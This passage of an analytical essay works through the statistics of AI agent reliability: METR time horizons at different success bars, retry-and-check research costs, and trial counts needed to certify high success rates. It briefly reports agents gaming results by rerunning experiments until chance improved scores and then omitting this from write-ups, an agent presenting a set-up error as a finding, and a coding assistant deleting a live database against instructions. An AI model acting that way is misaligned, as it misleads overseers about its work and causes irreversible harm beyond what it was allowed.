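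Progress looked better at the 50 percent bar. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated that the horizon had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 historically, and concluded that progress was probably only somewhat faster than the historical rate.

These two judgments used different standards as well as different bars, since one compared GPT-5 with AI 2027 and the other compared 2025 with earlier years. Comparing GPT-5 with o3 at both bars isolates the effect of the bar. METR added the two models to its chart 112 days apart. The 50 percent horizon grew from 92 to 137 minutes, equivalent to doubling every 6.4 months, which is slightly faster than the seven-month trend. The 80 percent horizon grew from 20 to 25 minutes, equivalent to doubling every 11 months, which is slower than the trend.

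Chance could explain the difference. METR's 95 percent confidence intervals for GPT-5's time horizon ran from 1 to 4.5 hours at 50 percent reliability and from 8 to 65 minutes at 80 percent. The gain from 20 to 25 minutes is small compared with the second interval.

Claude Opus 4.5 provided a clearer case at the end of the year. Its 50 percent horizon was more than five hours, so anyone who misread the graph as a forecast of the 50 percent horizon would have concluded that AI 2027 was right. But its 80 percent horizon was about 42 minutes, and the four-hour mark was almost six times as long.

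One of the forecasters replied to tdko that the graphed curve was a simplified version of their model, and that GPT-5 did not strongly contradict the original. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) later acknowledged an error in the graph, which accounted for part of the disagreement. The 80 percent horizon had grown at 0.66 times the pace of the graphed curve, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the model behind the scenario. Whether progress was behind the forecast therefore depended on which version of the forecast one used, even with the reliability bar fixed at 80 percent.

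That central trajectory implied an 80 percent horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. If the leading models' 80 percent horizon was between 4 and 10 hours in November, it would need another 13 to 18 months to reach 120 hours. Even their 50 percent horizon was only a third of the forecast. Yet Mowshowitz considers progress several months ahead of AI 2027, because the scenario had AI research speeding up 1.9-fold by the end of 2026 and METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had already roughly doubled in speed. A government using AI 2027 as its reference could have judged the technology early by the speed of research, or more than a year late by the 80 percent horizon.

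### Measurement errors in months

The delay formula also converts measurement errors into time. An error that doubles a model's measured horizon makes the model appear one doubling time ahead of where it is. The table compares several sources of error with the effect of changing the reliability bar, using a doubling time of 3.6 months.

| Source of the difference | Factor | Months |
|---|---|---|
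| Raising the bar from 50% to 80% | 3.1 to 10 | 6 to 12 |
| Raising the bar from 50% to 99% | 69 to 2,100 | 22 to 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.6's 95% interval, from end to end | 12.5 | 13 |
| Human times wrong by the typical difference between people | 2.3 in either direction | 4.3 in either direction |
| Leaving out the public tasks (Claude Opus 4.6) | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| New task suite in January 2026 (GPT-5) | 1.55 | 2.3 |
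| Taking failed human attempts into account | 1.28 to 1.47 | 1.3 to 2 |
| March 2026 correction (Claude Opus 4.6) | 1.2 | 1 |
| Companies' internal work instead of METR's tasks, at 80% | 33 to 41 | 18 to 19 |

The uncertainty about a single model's horizon can be as large as the effect of raising the reliability bar from 50 to 80 percent. If a government had set its threshold at a 50 percent horizon of 24 hours, Claude Opus 4.6 would have been about five months past it at the upper end of the model's interval (66 hours) and about eight months short of it at the lower end (5.3 hours). A trend fitted to many models is less affected, because errors specific to one model partly cancel out.

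The March correction was small by comparison. It reduced Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon from 14.5 to 12 hours, which moved the model back by one month. The January change of task suite affected GPT-5 more than twice as much.

Errors in the estimates of human task times affect the crossing dates more than the delay between reliability bars. If every task takes people 2.3 times as long as METR estimates, the leading models crossed each threshold 4.3 months earlier than they seemed to. But the 50 and 80 percent horizons would both grow by the same factor, so R would stay the same. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, and a change of that size would alter a 12-month delay by at most about five weeks.

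Random errors in human times make the delay look longer than it is, because they flatten the success curve and inflate the estimate of R. If removing those errors raised a model's slope from 0.8 to 1, the delay at 80 percent would fall from 9 months to about 7. The delays implied by METR's published pairs are therefore more likely to be too long than too short. ErnestScribbler found that including uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals for horizons by 14 percent.

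The choice of tasks can move the date more than the choice between 50 and 80 percent reliability. The gap Naam found between METR's tasks and companies' internal work amounts to 18 to 19 months if both horizons double every 3.6 months, though he probably overestimated the gap. But he found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. If that slower growth continues, agents will take longer than 19 months to do as well on the companies' own work as they appear to do now on METR's tasks.

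## What success rate does autonomous research need?

The success rate that autonomous research needs depends mainly on how easily and accurately someone can check the results. If a quick test reliably picks out the good results, an agent that fails half the time can still be very useful, because a laboratory can discard the failures and try again. But even an 80 percent success rate may be too low if errors are hard to detect and later work builds on them.

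### Trying many times and keeping what works

Suppose an agent succeeds with probability p on each attempt, an attempt costs c, and a check costs v. If attempts are independent and the check never errs, a laboratory needs 1/p attempts on average for each success, so

$$\text{cost per accepted result} = \frac{c+v}{p}$$

Raising the success rate from 50 to 80 percent cuts the cost of an accepted result by 37.5 percent, from 2(c + v) to 1.25(c + v). Raising it from 80 to 99 percent cuts the cost by a further 19 percent. At the 2026 rate of progress, agents take 6 to 12 months to improve from 50 to 80 percent on tasks of a given length. A laboratory whose agents were already cheaper than its staff would have little reason to wait that long before using them.

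Human attention may be scarcer than money. Suppose a task would take a researcher 40 hours, and checking an agent's attempt takes 4. The researcher then spends 4/p hours on checks for each accepted result, which gives

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{40}{4/p} = 10p$$

An agent that succeeds half the time lets the researcher get results five times as fast, and one that succeeds 80 percent of the time makes it eight times as fast. A twofold speed-up needs a success rate of only 20 percent. But the tenfold speed-up that METR was looking for in 2025 would require an agent that never fails, unless the checks became quicker. The required success rate therefore depends on how much acceleration a threshold is meant to detect.

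### When wrong results get through

Real checks miss errors. If a check passes every right result and also a share f of the wrong ones, then

$$\text{share of accepted results that are wrong} = \frac{f(1-p)}{p + f(1-p)}$$

The table assumes the check accepts a tenth of wrong results. The last column gives the chance that 20 accepted results are all correct, which matters if a project depends on every one of them.

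| Success rate | Wrong results among those accepted | Chance that all 20 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.1% | 15% |
| 80% | 2.4% | 61% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 90% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 98% |

An agent that seemed good enough for single results is too unreliable for this project at a 50 percent success rate and risky at 80 percent. A better check can make up for a lower success rate. If the check passed only 2.5 percent of wrong results, the agent with a 50 percent success rate would also have a 61 percent chance of getting all 20 right.

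The formulas treat errors as independent, but errors are often correlated. METR's repeated runs show that agents tend to fail on the same tasks each time. Suppose an agent always succeeds on half of its tasks and always fails on the other half. Retries never succeed in this case, so a laboratory should give up on a task after the first failure. If it instead tries each task up to five times, it spends one attempt on each task the agent can do and five on each task it can't. That makes six attempts per success, while the formula predicts two.

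A checker can also miss the same errors as the agent. Two independent checks that each pass a tenth of wrong results would together pass a hundredth, which would cut the share of accepted results that are wrong from 9.1 to 1 percent at p = 0.5. If both checkers miss the same errors, the second adds nothing. This is a particular concern when AI models check work by similar models. Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on newer models in *The shelf life of LLM findings*. Most had weakened or disappeared, but the tendency of AI judges to prefer their own output had become stronger.

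Correlated errors also change the odds for the 20 results. If all 20 rely on one script, they will probably be either all correct or all wrong. At p = 0.5, the chance that all are correct could then be as high as 91 percent, with a 9 percent chance that all are wrong. The average number of wrong results is 1.8 whether or not the errors are correlated.

An error also does more damage the longer it goes unnoticed. Suppose a laboratory notices a wrong result only after building ten others on it, and has to redo those ten. At p = 0.5, each accepted result then leads to about 0.9 redone results on average, compared with 0.24 at p = 0.8. If the laboratory noticed after one further result, the figures would be 0.09 and 0.02. The 15 percent in the table is therefore too pessimistic for research in which mistakes are found quickly, for example because the next experiment fails.

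### Work with a quick automatic check

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well AI models choose experiments. Its eight tasks include curating training data, fine-tuning models and modelling human preferences. The model under test only describes experiments and interprets the results. A separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code, so differences in programming skill don't affect the comparison. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one H100 AI chip and at most 120 hours of clock time. The researchers recruited 24 experts, had at least two attempt each task under the same limits, and used the best expert attempt as the baseline.

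Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this baseline, meaning it reached the same score with less than half the computing time. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results varied greatly between tasks. But the comparison is between the model's average run and the best human run, so if anything it favours the experts.

This kind of research suits the retry-and-check model well. Each experiment gets a score, usually within minutes once the work is ready to grade, and a bad idea wastes only the computing time it used. Failure is also inexpensive, since an average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5, compared with $9,123 with an expert. Suppose a run could only succeed or fail, and checking it took an expert four hours at the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assumed. An agent that succeeded once in 12 attempts would then cost about as much per success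 as an expert who never failed.

EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions on 86 of 100 Scientific Coding Tasks* (2026) reports a similar result in scientific programming, where agents had up to 12 hours to improve working programs and hidden tests then scored their work.

An automatic score can still mislead, and repeated attempts make this more likely. If a useless method has a 10 percent chance of appearing to work in any one run, the chance that it appears to work at least once in ten runs is

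$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

A laboratory that keeps only the best result would then accept most of the useless methods it tried ten times.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each received 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. Sol's best method achieved 15 percent of the paper's improvement after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable's achieved none. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced better scores, although their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out, so the researchers had to check every result themselves.

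The experts in TasteVal were more careful about noise than Claude Fable 5.1, which rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the best experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. TasteVal limits the damage from mistaking noise for progress by showing models their scores on one set of data and grading the final submission on another. A laboratory that wanted to use an unreliable agent would need to hold back unseen data in a similar way.

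Jaffe and Sherburn also withheld the scoring method and the validation data on four tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to about 0.06. Neither drop is statistically significant with so few tasks. The experts had access to the scores, so the lower figures understate how the models would compare with people working without them. Both models usually built their own test data. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that resembled the hidden data, while Opus 4.5 mostly reused its training data, which often predicted the final score poorly.

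### Work that a person has to judge

Epoch AI has also tested whether models can do its staff's work, which includes designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if a person had submitted it.

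*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found in November that, even with newer models, none of the six tested met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of general capability. On research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts, even though the main advantage of a cheap agent is that it can make many. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

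Meeting 65 percent of the criteria is different from succeeding 65 percent of the time. If a task had ten criteria and an agent met each one independently with a probability of 65 percent, it would meet all ten in only about 1 percent of attempts. At 82 percent per criterion, it would meet all ten in 14 percent. To complete 80 percent of such tasks, it would need to meet each criterion almost 98 percent of the time. Real criteria aren't independent, since a good plan helps with several at once, but an agent can clearly earn a respectable partial score and still have a success rate near zero.

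One of the October failures shows why such work takes so much effort to check. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but gave them too small a token budget (the limit on how much text they can produce), so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. A reviewer who read only the write-up could easily have believed this, because the numbers were real and the mistake was in the set-up.

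By contrast, Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. This success rate is high enough because a person can see at a glance whether a chart is acceptable and ask for another if it isn't.

Choosing what to research is harder still to check. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and compared their answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of 92 pairs, while the estimated agreement among humans was 77 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent, and the margin of error with 92 pairs is about 10 points, so the model's result was barely distinguishable from guessing. Human agreement was only 77 percent even after the researchers had discussed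 their disagreements and discarded the labels they felt unsure about, so nobody could apply a 95 percent reliability bar to this kind of work.

Models also have difficulty choosing questions outside AI research. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models could design better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. Similarly, models did poorly at designing useful evaluations in METR's judgment tasks.

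### Do errors build up over a long run?

Errors can compound within one attempt as well as between results. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes 100 dependent steps in 37 percent of attempts. To complete them in 80 percent of attempts, it would need to get each step right about 99.8 percent of the time. Self-correction could also raise the completion rate to about this level. If the agent noticed and repaired four out of five of its mistakes before they did any harm, it would complete all 100 steps in 82 percent of attempts.

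Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, studied this build-up in 10,664 runs by nine models. The tasks were artificial, so that a program could check every step. In one, an agent had to follow a hidden chain of links, using a tool at each link to find the next. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, succeeded every time on chains of four steps, 87 percent of the time on eight and 13 percent on sixteen. With a constant risk per step, doubling the chain from eight to sixteen would have squared the success rate:

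$$0.87^2 \approx 76\%$$

The actual decline was far steeper. Across all the study's long runs, accuracy per step fell from 58 percent in the first third to 44 percent in the last, and agents rarely recovered from an error. Part of that fall may come from earlier mistakes, since one wrong account balance makes later balances wrong even if the agent calculates them correctly. The fall is therefore weak evidence that agents get worse at individual steps as a run goes on.

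Mittal also tested whether the growing record of earlier steps was causing the decline. Shortening the record made the decline steeper, which suggests that the models needed it. A laboratory that trims an agent's history to save money could make long runs less reliable.

The exact numbers almost certainly don't apply to the leading agents of late 2026. Mittal's models included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, both more than two years old, and 44 percent of the findings that Queen and Zou retested had largely disappeared in newer models. Current agents work through far more than sixteen steps and seem to stay productive for longer. In TasteVal, 43 percent of Fable 5.1's runs improved on their chosen submission after the first 30 of the 40 computing hours, compared with 21 percent of GPT-5's.

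The value of finding errors early probably does carry over. Mittal recommends checking individual steps wherever they are easy to test, because a run that has gone wrong can look normal until it ends. In the retry-and-check model, early checks reduce the number of failures and also the cost of each one, because the laboratory can stop a failing run after an hour instead of paying for the whole week.

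### What an average success rate hides

Two agents with the same success rate can differ greatly in how much trouble their failures cause. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on fields such as aviation and nuclear power to divide reliability into four dimensions. This is the Princeton study that found reliability has improved much less than accuracy. The researchers tested 15 models on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, running each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, changed data formats, and asked agents how confident they were.

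| Dimension | What it measures | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, follow similar steps and cost similar amounts | Outcomes varied for all models, and small models often matched or beat large ones |
| Robustness | Whether performance holds up when conditions change | Most models coped well with faulty tools, but many were sensitive to reworded instructions |
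| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | Confidence levels became more accurate, but on the general-assistant tasks models got no better at telling their successes from their failures |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm results | The newest models broke fewer rules, and serious violations were rare |

Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of outcomes on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on that task, and then average over tasks. An agent with an 80 percent chance of success on every task scores 0.36, while one that always completes the same 80 percent of tasks and always fails the rest scores 1. Five runs per task is a small sample for this measure, since an agent whose results were coin tosses would score about 0.2 on average rather than 0.

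Higher consistency isn't always better for research, because retrying helps only when an agent's results vary. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that variety is also useful in brainstorming and that people can weight the dimensions to suit their purpose.

An agent's ability to recognise its failures can matter more than its success rate. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time, flags four out of five of its failures, and never flags a success. Out of 100 attempts, it submits 50 right results and 10 wrong ones. A check that passes a tenth of wrong results lets one through, so about 2 percent of the accepted results are wrong. With the same check, an agent that succeeds 80 percent of the time but never flags anything has a slightly higher error rate, 2.4 percent, and needs slightly more checks per right result. The errors that an agent fails to notice are probably also harder for a checker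 to find, which would reduce the first agent's advantage. Agents that present noise or a faulty set-up as a discovery don't have this advantage.

The severity of rare failures can outweigh every other factor. Suppose one failure in a hundred does damage equal to the cost of 500 ordinary attempts, for instance by destroying a dataset that took months to collect. At a 50 percent success rate, the average damage per attempt is then 2.5 times the cost of an attempt, and at 80 percent it equals that cost. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide rare disasters. They cite a case in which the company Replit's programming assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

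Rabanser and colleagues didn't test agents on AI research, and they used only one set-up for each group of tasks, so their results may not transfer to a laboratory. But their argument about autonomy doesn't depend on the particular scores. A person who reviews an agent's work catches many failures that would otherwise take effect. They conclude that agents should be more reliable the more autonomy they have, and that an agent with a 90 percent success rate might be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

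### Which bar suits which research?

The bars in this table are rough judgments based on the arithmetic and evidence above.

| Kind of research work | How people can check it | Reasonable bar |
|---|---|---|
| Improving code or a training method against a score | Automatic test on data the agent hasn't seen | 50% or lower |
| Analysing data or implementing a known method | A person reviews it much faster than they could do it | About 80% |
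| Producing datasets, tools or findings that many later projects use | Errors may not appear for months | 95% or higher, or a much better check |
| Choosing questions and research directions | Expert opinion, with frequent disagreement | No meaningful percentage yet |
| Taking actions that nobody can undo | Too late once the agent has acted | A limit on the worst failures as well as a success rate |

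Researchers disagree about whether reliability needs attention separate from capability. Some expect it to improve with capability, since an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only of perfect agents, and that developers keep moving to harder tasks on which agents are far from perfect. Their data support them on consistency, but less so on safety and the accuracy of stated confidence, which improved as models became more capable.

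Researchers disagree about how close agents are to doing research alone. In October 2026, Jaffe and Sherburn found a model that chose experiments more efficiently than experts, while Owen and Bye concluded that AI was far from automating AI research. Jaffe and Sherburn's test, TasteVal, gives a model a problem with a clear score, whereas Owen and Bye's test for Epoch required a new technique and compared it with a published success. Epoch's standard is demanding because a published method is usually one success among many human ideas that failed.

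The dispute is partly about how much originality research needs. Jaffe and Sherburn examined 540 of the models' submissions and found none with a component that was new to the literature. Most were tuned versions of a known recipe or combinations of existing ones. But none of the experts' submissions had a new component either, so the lack of one doesn't distinguish models from people on projects of this size.

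The deeper disagreement is about how much AI progress comes from work that a quick test can check. If most of it does, agents with a 50 percent success rate could speed up research substantially, and a 99 percent threshold would be reached years too late. However, Jaffe and Sherburn warn that the gains so far have come mainly from fairly shallow optimisation, and that the trend may slow if further progress requires new ideas.

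## How many trials does it take to certify a high success rate on long tasks?

To show with 95 percent confidence that an agent succeeds on more than 80 percent of tasks, a laboratory has to see it complete at least 14 different tasks without a failure. To show a success rate above 99 percent with the same confidence, it has to see at least 299. If each of those 299 tasks takes a person a working week, timing one person on each would take about 12,000 hours.

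### The zero-failure rule

Suppose an agent succeeds with probability p on every task, independently of the others. It completes n tasks in a row with probability pⁿ. A strict test should rarely pass an agent whose success rate is only at the bar. If "rarely" means at most 5 percent of the time, and p is the bar, then

$$p^n \le 0.05 \quad\text{and so}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln p}$$

Certifying an 80 percent success rate at the 5 percent significance level takes 14 straight successes. An agent with a true success rate of exactly 80 percent would succeed 14 times in a row 4.4 percent of the time, but 13 times in a row 5.5 percent of the time.

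A laboratory can allow a failure if it runs more trials. An agent can fail once in n different places, so the condition becomes

$$p^n + n\,p^{n-1}(1-p) \le 0.05$$

| Bar | Trials with no failures | With one failure allowed | With two allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |

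Dividing the permitted failure rate by ten requires about ten times as many trials. The confidence level matters less. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND study of driverless-car testing, note that carmakers sometimes accept 50 percent confidence for components. Certifying a 99 percent success rate takes 69 straight successes at that confidence level and 459 at 99 percent confidence.

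The 95 percent confidence level means that an agent below the bar would fail the test at least 95 percent of the time. An agent that passes doesn't necessarily have a 95 percent chance of being above the bar, because that chance also depends on which agents the laboratory tests. If all of them are below the bar, any that pass are certified wrongly.

### Error bars for small tests

The same formula gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after n straight successes:

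$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 100 straight successes, the failure rate is probably below 3 percent, and after 1,000 it is probably below 0.3 percent. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces the reasoning to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to safety tests, where a failure is a harmful answer.

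When some attempts fail, an exact binomial interval gives an upper limit on the failure rate. This limit is the rate at which that many failures or fewer would occur only 5 percent of the time. For 5 failures in 100 trials, the limit is 10.2 percent, so 95 successes are not quite enough to certify a 90 percent success rate.

Many AI evaluations instead use a normal approximation, which takes the measured success rate plus or minus about two standard errors. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that this works badly on small tests. If an agent gets 20 out of 20 questions right, the standard error is zero, so the approximation implies a success rate of exactly 100 percent. The zero-failure rule supports only the claim that the rate is above 86 percent. In simulations with 100 questions, the approximation's 95 percent intervals contained the true rate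 92.5 percent of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is more accurate than the usual normal approximation, because exact intervals are usually wider than necessary. The extra width is worth having for certification, because it limits to 5 percent the chance of passing an agent that is exactly at the threshold. A one-sided Wilson interval would certify a 99 percent success rate after 268 straight successes, but an agent whose true rate is exactly 99 percent would pass that test 6.8 percent of the time.

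### Good agents often fail strict tests

An agent that truly succeeds 99.5 percent of the time fails half as often as a 99 percent bar allows. It passes the 299-trial test with a probability of only

$$0.995^{299} \approx 22\%$$

and therefore fails it 78 percent of the time. Allowing one failure in 473 trials helps only a little, since the agent still fails that test 68 percent of the time. To pass this agent nine times out of ten, and still pass a 99 percent agent at most one time in 20, a laboratory would need about 2,550 trials and would have to allow up to 17 failures.

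The problem is similar at lower bars. An agent with a 90 percent success rate has a 77 percent chance of failing the 14-trial test for an 80 percent bar. A test that this agent would pass nine times out of ten would need about 110 trials.

Failing a strict test is weak evidence that an agent is below the bar. Kaur compares failure rates of 1 percent and 0.5 percent in a test with 520 trials. Zero failures would favour the lower rate by a factor of about 14, and one failure would still favour it by about 7, because an agent with a 1 percent failure rate would be expected to fail about five times.

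### Stopping early

A laboratory can end a zero-failure test at the first failure, since the agent can no longer pass. An agent with a 90 percent success rate would then attempt about 10 of the 299 tasks on average. Stopping early saves nothing on agents that pass, and it saves little if the laboratory starts all the runs at once.

Sequential tests can also stop early when an agent is doing well. The best-known version, developed by Abraham Wald in the 1940s, compares two success rates, such as 80 percent (too low) and 90 percent (good enough). The evaluator starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 after each success and by 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 after each failure. The agent passes if the score reaches 18 and fails if the score drops to about 0.1. With these limits, an agent whose true success rate is 80 percent passes about 5 percent of the time, and one whose true rate is 90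 percent fails about 10 percent of the time.

An agent can pass this test with 25 straight successes. The test takes an average of roughly 65 trials for an agent with a 90 percent success rate and 45 for one with an 80 percent rate, compared with 110 for a fixed-length test. For success rates of 99 and 99.5 percent, the averages are roughly 1,000 and 1,500 trials, compared with 2,550 for a fixed-length test.

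These savings depend on the laboratory choosing the limits in advance and reporting every test. Suppose it instead repeats the 14-trial test with new tasks until the agent passes, up to ten times, and publishes only the pass. An agent with a true success rate of exactly 80 percent would then have a 36 percent chance of being certified.

### Using earlier evidence

An evaluator who already knows something about an agent might need fewer trials. Bayesian statistics can use this knowledge by assigning a probability to each possible success rate before testing and updating it after each trial. If the evaluator initially considers every success rate equally likely, it takes 298 straight successes to reach a 95 percent probability that the rate exceeds 99 percent, only one fewer than the 299 needed without the Bayesian method.

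Stronger prior beliefs reduce the number of trials much more. Suppose an evaluator is sure that the agent succeeds either 95 or 99.5 percent of the time, with both equally likely. Then 64 straight successes are enough for 95 percent confidence in the higher rate. But the evaluator assumed that no agent has a rate in between, so one with a 98 percent success rate would have a 27 percent chance of passing this test.

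Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined whether a developer's record could justify strong beliefs. If a development method has produced n successful products out of n, and the evaluator knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that the next product will also succeed is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

If three earlier models all met the bar, the next one would therefore have only an 80 percent chance of meeting it. Even this estimate assumes that the new model resembles the old ones, which is doubtful when each generation has new abilities.

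Earlier evidence still deserves some weight. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a safety engineers' mailing list, a participant who co-wrote a later analysis of Kalra and Paddock's problem argues for asking how much test driving adds to what developers could already claim. Nobody would build a driverless car without taking precautions first, so it is unrealistic to assume that nothing is known about its safety beforehand. An evaluator of a research agent could publish the result with and without the earlier evidence, to show how much of the confidence came from the new trials.

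### Why six runs of a task are not six trials

METR runs each task about six times, but an agent tends to succeed or fail on the same tasks each time. Suppose an agent always completes 95 percent of tasks and always fails the rest. A laboratory picks 50 tasks at random and runs each six times, for 300 runs in total. The agent succeeds in all 300 if none of the 50 tasks is one it can't do, and the chance of that is

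$$0.95^{50} \approx 7.7\%$$

With 300 different tasks, the chance would be about one in five million. A laboratory that treated the repeated runs as separate trials could therefore easily certify an agent with a 95 percent success rate as better than 99 percent.

The usual correction uses the correlation ρ between runs of the same task, which is 0 if the runs are independent and 1 if they always agree. If each task has m runs, then

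$$\text{equivalent independent trials} = \frac{\text{total runs}}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

METR's results for GPT-5 allow a rough estimate of ρ. Near its 50 percent horizon, the model had mixed results on only about a third of tasks. If it had an even chance on each of those, ρ is about 2/3. Dividing six runs by the correction gives

$$\frac{6}{1 + 5 \times \frac{2}{3}} \approx 1.4$$

Six runs of one task are therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent trials. Six runs of each of the 228 tasks in METR's January suite would total 1,368 runs but be equivalent to only about 316 independent trials, spread over tasks of very different lengths.

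The correlation may be lower on tasks that an agent almost always completes. In Zhao's model, with a slope of 0.8 and a constant hazard, it falls from 0.46 at the 50 percent horizon to 0.26 at the 99 percent horizon, where six runs would count as 2.6 independent trials. If the hazard rises during a task, the correlation can stay near 0.7. The correction describes the uncertainty in an average score, so it is only approximate for a zero-failure test.

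Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured the correlation between runs of the same question by running agents 64 times on each question in GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. The correlation ranged from 0.30, for GPT-4o on the hardest questions, to 0.77, for GPT-5 on easier ones. Six runs of one question would be worth 2.4 independent trials at a correlation of 0.30 and 1.2 at 0.77.

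Adding more runs soon stops helping, because repeated runs of one task are worth at most 1/ρ independent trials. At a correlation ρ of 2/3, even a thousand runs are worth no more than 1.5 trials. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found the same limit when AI models judged answers. Ten ratings of an item by one model were worth between one and two independent ratings, so asking an AI judge to grade a report ten times is little better than asking once.

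A laboratory with a fixed budget should therefore add tasks before it adds runs per task. In an example from Mustahsan and colleagues, 400 runs split evenly across 100 tasks give a standard error 68 percent smaller than 400 runs split evenly across ten.

Similar tasks cause the same problem as repeated runs. METR's 228 tasks belong to 79 families, according to Nguyen and Fithian. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes a standard error that adjusts for such groups. Each task counts as a separate observation if results within a group are unrelated, but the whole group counts as one observation if they always agree. In that case, METR's suite would provide 79 trials, enough to certify a 95 percent success rate but not 99 percent.

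### What the human baselines cost

A claim about 40-hour tasks requires tasks that really take people about 40 hours. One human baseline for each of 299 such tasks would take

$$299 \times 40 = 11{,}960 \text{ hours}$$

or about six working years. The 14 tasks for an 80 percent bar would take 560 hours, and the 2,995 tasks for a 99.9 percent bar would take about 60 working years.

Money is not the main obstacle. At $119 an hour, the rate that Jaffe and Sherburn assumed for their experts, 11,960 hours cost about $1.4 million, which a government or a large AI company could afford. If 299 engineers worked in parallel, they could finish in a week. These figures hold only if everyone succeeds at the first attempt and one measurement per task is enough. With four attempts per task, which is typical in METR's data, the total rises to about 48,000 hours and $5.7 million. The laboratory could reuse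 the times for later models if it kept the tasks out of their training data.

Creating the tasks may be harder than paying for the baselines. In a January 2026 note, METR estimated that measuring a 99 percent horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks at each of several lengths, far more than the 31 long tasks in its January suite. Without that variety, a test could leave out the kinds of tasks the agent would fail in real use.

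The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If 2 percent were broken, METR would estimate every model's 99 percent horizon as zero. In a 299-trial test, a perfect agent would have only a 5 percent chance of passing if 1 percent of tasks were broken, and a 74 percent chance if 0.1 percent were. An evaluator could inspect each failure and remove the broken tasks, but would need to inspect the successes just as carefully, because removing only the unfair failures would leave the unfair passes in the agent's score.

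### Proving that an agent is above the bar, or still below it

The tests so far assume an agent is no better than the bar until its results show otherwise. A pause trigger may need the opposite test, which assumes the agent has crossed the bar until enough failures show that it hasn't.

Suppose an agent attempts 14 tasks and the bar is an 80 percent success rate. If it fails none, the result shows that it is above the bar. If it fails six or more, the result shows that it is below the bar, because an agent at exactly 80 percent would fail that many only 4.4 percent of the time. One to five failures are not enough to show either. The table gives the probability of each outcome.

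| True success rate | Shown to be above 80% | Neither | Shown to be below 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.1% | 49% | 51% |
| 70% | 0.7% | 77% | 22% |
| 85% | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| 90% | 23% | 77% | 0.1% |
| 95% | 49% | 51% | less than 0.1% |

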